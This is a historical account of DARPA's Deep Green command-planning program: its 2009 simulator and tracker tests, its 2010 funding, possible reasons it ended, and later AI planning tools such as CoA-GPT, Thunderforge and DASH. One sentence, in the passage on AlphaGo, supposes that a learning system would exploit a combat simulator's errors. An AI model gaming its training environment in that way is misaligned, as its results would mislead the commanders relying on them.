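In 2009 an external team tested BAE's simulator for realism and speed. To assess realism, two military experts scored 28 short vignettes, each built around one task or decision. They rated 12 (43 percent) acceptable, 14 partially acceptable, meaning that the capability still needed work, and 2 unacceptable. Hinrichs and colleagues report that 93 percent reached at least minimum fidelity, a figure that includes the partially acceptable vignettes.

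The simulator did best on simple actions. The experts rated all four vignettes about movement acceptable, as well as both about attacking by fire from a distance. They gave only partial marks to vignettes about seizing ground, pinning an enemy in place and screening a force. They also answered 17 questions about each vignette, and found the movement, the use of terrain and the range of outcomes believable. They considered the probabilities realistic too, but did not compare them with the results of actual battles.

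One of the two failures was a vignette about blocking an enemy. The other involved decision points, the branches a commander writes into a plan in advance, which the team had not yet implemented. This was a large gap in the first-year system, because Deep Green's purpose was to prepare a commander for such branches.

The speed tests used four larger scenarios, each with three COAs per side, making nine pairings. The goal was to simulate all nine in half an hour. BAE's simulator took less than two minutes, running the pairings in parallel on a server and the map calculations on separate laptops. DARPA's target for the end of the third phase was three minutes, which also included presenting the results to the commander.

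The simulation was less realistic in the larger scenarios. Some units never moved, because their orders depended on a decision point. Units in different engagements also failed to coordinate as the plan required. This fault is harder to repair, because it comes from the same division of the battle that keeps the graph small. In some vignettes the simulator put a unit and the reserve following it into separate engagements, so the reserve could not take over. CADET had planned in small increments because of the same interdependence. Hinrichs and colleagues expected to need more elaborate bookkeeping across engagements.

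### Following the real battle

BAE's version also needed the part of Crystal Ball that compares incoming reports with the futures graphs. *Real-time Futures Graph Tracking Visualization and Analysis Tool* (Fahey, 2011), an MIT master's thesis, describes this "tracker" and a set of tools for testing it. The commander sketches possible enemy COAs, and the tracker estimates which one the enemy is actually following.

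It usually did so with a particle filter, which represents uncertainty with many particles, each standing for one possible situation. The tracker moves every particle forward according to the likelihoods in the graph, weights it by how well it fits the latest report, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. Suppose 600 of 1,000 particles represent an attack on the Tragedia bridge and 400 represent an attack on Cujo. A patrol then reports enemy vehicles on a road. If the chance of such a report is 60 percent when the target is Tragedia and 20 percent when it is Cujo, the total weights are 600 × 0.6 = 360 and 400 × 0.2 = 80. The new set has about 818 particles for Tragedia and 182 for Cujo.

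More particles usually give a better estimate but take longer to process. Friendly vehicles reported every few minutes, which added up to thousands of messages in a battle. When the tracker fell behind, its message queue filled and the software discarded reports.

Testers had checked only whether the tracker identified the right graph by the end of a battle. Fahey measured how often it ranked the right graph first throughout the battle, with an option to count late errors more heavily. In one run that Fahey shows, the tracker made mistakes early on, understandably, since the candidate graphs began with similar situations. But it also failed to identify the right graph at the end, when it had the most evidence. Fahey gives no average over many runs.

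Recorded battles were scarce, and nobody could be sure which COA the enemy had followed in them. Fahey therefore wrote a program that picks a path through a futures graph and generates the reports that vehicles would send along it. This provides plenty of test data with a known answer. However, the true future is always in the graph, so these tests cannot measure how the tracker behaves when the enemy does something nobody sketched.

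DARPA had wanted Crystal Ball to tell the commander when to prepare new options. In the system Fahey describes, the commander could watch graphs of the changing likelihoods, but the decision to abandon the sketched COAs and plan again "falls entirely in his own judgment."

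## 2009–2026: the end of the program and later planning systems

In early 2010 DARPA still planned to expand Deep Green, although writers usually date the program to about 2007–2009. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), part of its February budget request, lists $10.9 million for Deep Green in fiscal year 2009, an estimated $19.3 million for fiscal 2010 (October 2009 to September 2010), and a request for another $17.7 million for fiscal 2011. The contractors' first year of work ended in 2009, and the contest between BAE and SAIC most likely did too.

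### Where the money went in 2010

DARPA's list of research funding for fiscal 2010 has ten entries for Deep Green. The amounts are obligations, which are sums the government had legally committed and recipients could spend later.

| Recipient | Obligated in fiscal 2010 |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems | $10,491,115 |
| SAIC (two contracts) | $2,214,654 |
| Schafer Corporation | $941,858 |
| Adapx | $373,725 |
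| CACI Technologies | $300,000 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | $100,000 |
| Northrop Grumman Information Technology (two contracts) | $87,529 |
| Army simulation and training technology center | $60,000 |
| Total | $14,568,881 |

BAE received 72 percent of the total, about twice its first-year award, under a contract that dates from 2008, judging by its number. SAIC received its share under two other contracts, one of them apparently new in 2010, and nothing under the contract it had won in 2008.

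DARPA therefore probably chose BAE's version to continue. SAIC's original contract supports this reading, because its two option years were worth about $35 million together, an average of nearly $18 million each. One such year would have exceeded the whole program's 2009 budget and used almost all of the 2010 estimate. The list doesn't describe the work, though, so SAIC may have gone on to supply simulation support or parts of its own design.

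Schafer, CACI and Booz Allen also appear beside dozens of unrelated DARPA programs, which suggests they provided management and technical advice. Applied Research Associates, the independent tester in 2008, has no Deep Green entry. DARPA may have paid for its work in advance or given the testing to someone else.

The contract with Adapx, which made pen and speech input software, also appears to be new. If the Army office that issued it numbered its contracts in order, it came well after SAIC's new contract, and DARPA was still starting new work on Deep Green some way into fiscal 2010.

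The total is $4.7 million below the February estimate. This is weak evidence of a cut, because DARPA normally has two years to commit a year's research money.

### What was still missing

In the budget request, DARPA reported sketching and speech tools for 2009, along with fast models that generate possible futures, automatic evaluation of those futures, and an interface for seeing the later effects of a decision. These correspond to Sketch to Plan, Blitzkrieg, part of Crystal Ball, and Sketch to Decide. DARPA gave no test scores for any of them.

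Deep Green's components did not yet form a system. The goals for 2010 included building "an initial prototype Deep Green system" and extending the software that monitors an operation and updates the likelihood of each future. That software matches the tracker in Fahey's thesis on BAE's version. Until both goals were met, nobody could test whether Deep Green's warnings would come early enough to be useful.

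DARPA also planned to add air defense, intelligence and military engineering in 2010. Engineering alone could change the river battle in the 2007 study, whose 28 pairings assume that vehicles can cross only at the three bridges. An enemy with bridging equipment might cross elsewhere. Each added function would therefore have made the futures graph larger as well as more realistic.

DARPA set even harder goals for 2011. It wanted Deep Green systems at brigade and battalion level to coordinate with each other, and it wanted to demonstrate the technology in exercises against "a live, intelligent enemy". The exercises would have tested it against an opponent who could do something nobody had sketched, which Fahey's generated test data could not do. DARPA also meant to finish transferring the technology to the Army's existing command systems that year.

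In the 2009 test, experts found only 12 of 28 vignettes from BAE's simulator fully acceptable, and the simulator could not yet handle decision points. DARPA allowed only about two years to fix such faults, combine the components, add new types of units, test the system against a live opponent and hand over the result.

One weakness of Deep Green's design was that it took the shared picture of the battlefield as given. A separate program, the Advanced Tactical Battle Manager, was to address this by tracking what a headquarters knew during an operation and helping plan reconnaissance to identify the enemy's state. It would also look for weak points in the predicted enemy course of action. DARPA estimated $10.8 million for the program in 2010. A tool of this kind might have helped discover that the enemy had spotted the reconnaissance company in the river battle. DARPA's description of the two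 programs mentions no plan to connect them.

### Why the program ended

In February 2010, DARPA expected to finish Deep Green in fiscal 2011, close to the early-2011 finish that Surdu had first announced. Its budget request therefore gives no reason for ending the program early. DARPA requested $17.7 million for 2011, but the request does not prove that it spent the money.

A general shortage of money is one of the weaker explanations for Deep Green's end. The part of DARPA's budget that contained Deep Green lost $30.4 million in 2009, partly to pay for work on an H1N1 influenza vaccine, and $24.3 million in 2010. Yet the estimate for Deep Green rose by 76 percent between 2009 and 2010. By contrast, a neighboring program that added learning software to command systems had a planned ending, and its funding went from $10.9 million in 2010 to nothing in 2011.

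Changes in DARPA's leadership do not explain an end in 2009 either. Regina Dugan became director in July of that year, and the request to continue Deep Green came seven months later. DARPA's funding lists show the program in the Information Processing Techniques Office in 2008 and in the Information Innovation Office in 2010. This move was part of a wider reorganization. A translation program and a compiler program were in two different offices on the 2009 list, and both were in the new office by 2010. Deep Green survived the move, though new managers could still have canceled it later in 2010.

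The technical problems were serious, but DARPA knew about many of them when it gave BAE another $10.5 million, so the faults found in 2009 were not enough to end the program. Integration could have revealed worse ones. In a laboratory, researchers can manage individual faults such as a sketch with a missing detail, a simulator that separates a unit from its reserve, or a tracker that follows the wrong graph. Once the components are joined, each passes its errors to the next, and the commander sees only a warning that looks reliable or no warning at all.

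The lack of an Army buyer is also a plausible reason for the program's end. DARPA develops technology but relies on the armed services to adopt and maintain it. One year before the planned handover, DARPA wrote that Deep Green "will transition to the U.S. Army", but named no Army office that had agreed to take it. It gave much more detail about another program in the same budget, which coordinated reconnaissance aircraft, reporting a signed memorandum with the Army, training with soldiers at two bases and work with a named program manager. Deep Green may have had an agreement that DARPA did not mention.

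These last two explanations fit the record best. The Army had little reason to commit to a system that did not yet work as a whole, and without an Army sponsor DARPA had less reason to pay for more repairs. This is an inference from the state of the program in 2010, not a documented account of its end.

### What came after

The sketching work outlasted the program. Adapx developed Sketch-Thru-Plan, which lets an officer draw on a digital map while naming units and tasks aloud, and converts both into a plan that other command software can use. The officer can name a unit instead of taking the time to draw it, and mark a position that would be awkward to describe. The tool is useful even if nobody can predict the battle, because a staff has to enter its plan into a computer anyway. That made it much easier to separate from Deep Green than Crystal Ball was, since Crystal Ball needed the simulator,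 the graph and a steady flow of reports.

Deep Green also attracted attention in China. Hu Xiaofeng, a wargaming specialist at the Chinese military's National Defense University, was among the writers who discussed it alongside AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo suggested a way around one of Deep Green's difficulties because it learned which moves were worth examining and did not have to examine every branch. But it learned by playing huge numbers of games under exact rules, with both players' stones visible. A military version would need a combat simulator accurate enough to learn from, or it would learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

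Large language models later changed how options are written. In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory presented CoA-GPT. A user gives it the mission, the available forces, a description or image of the terrain, and relevant military doctrine. The model proposes courses of action within seconds and revises them when the commander comments. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II that they had adapted to represent military units.

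CoA-GPT reverses the division of labor that Surdu had defended, in which people created options and software explored the consequences. It also avoids much of the work of Sketch to Plan, since a language model can accept ordinary written instructions. But its plans are checked less rigorously. A fluent plan can contain an impossible movement or ignore an obvious enemy reply, and success in one adapted game is weak evidence that the system would work for a brigade in real terrain. CoA-GPT has no counterpart to the futures graph, so a commander who wants to know how a plan might fail still has to simulate it or wargame it by hand.

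Two US military projects of 2025 brought language models and similar tools closer to use in working headquarters. In March, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge. This system was to help the staffs of the Indo-Pacific and European commands draft plans and test them with simulations. It addresses whole theaters of war, while Deep Green was meant for a brigade. Theater planners often have days or weeks, so a three-minute response matters less to them.

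The US Air Force's DASH experiments were closer to Deep Green in tempo. Teams of officers handled simulated air-battle problems with and without software that recommended courses of action. The software produced more options than people did and took seconds rather than minutes. However, an officer who presented results in September 2025 warned that not all of the software's options were workable.

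Software that writes options in seconds also creates far more pairings of the two sides' options to check. Ten options per side produce 100 pairings, compared with the nine that Deep Green had to handle.
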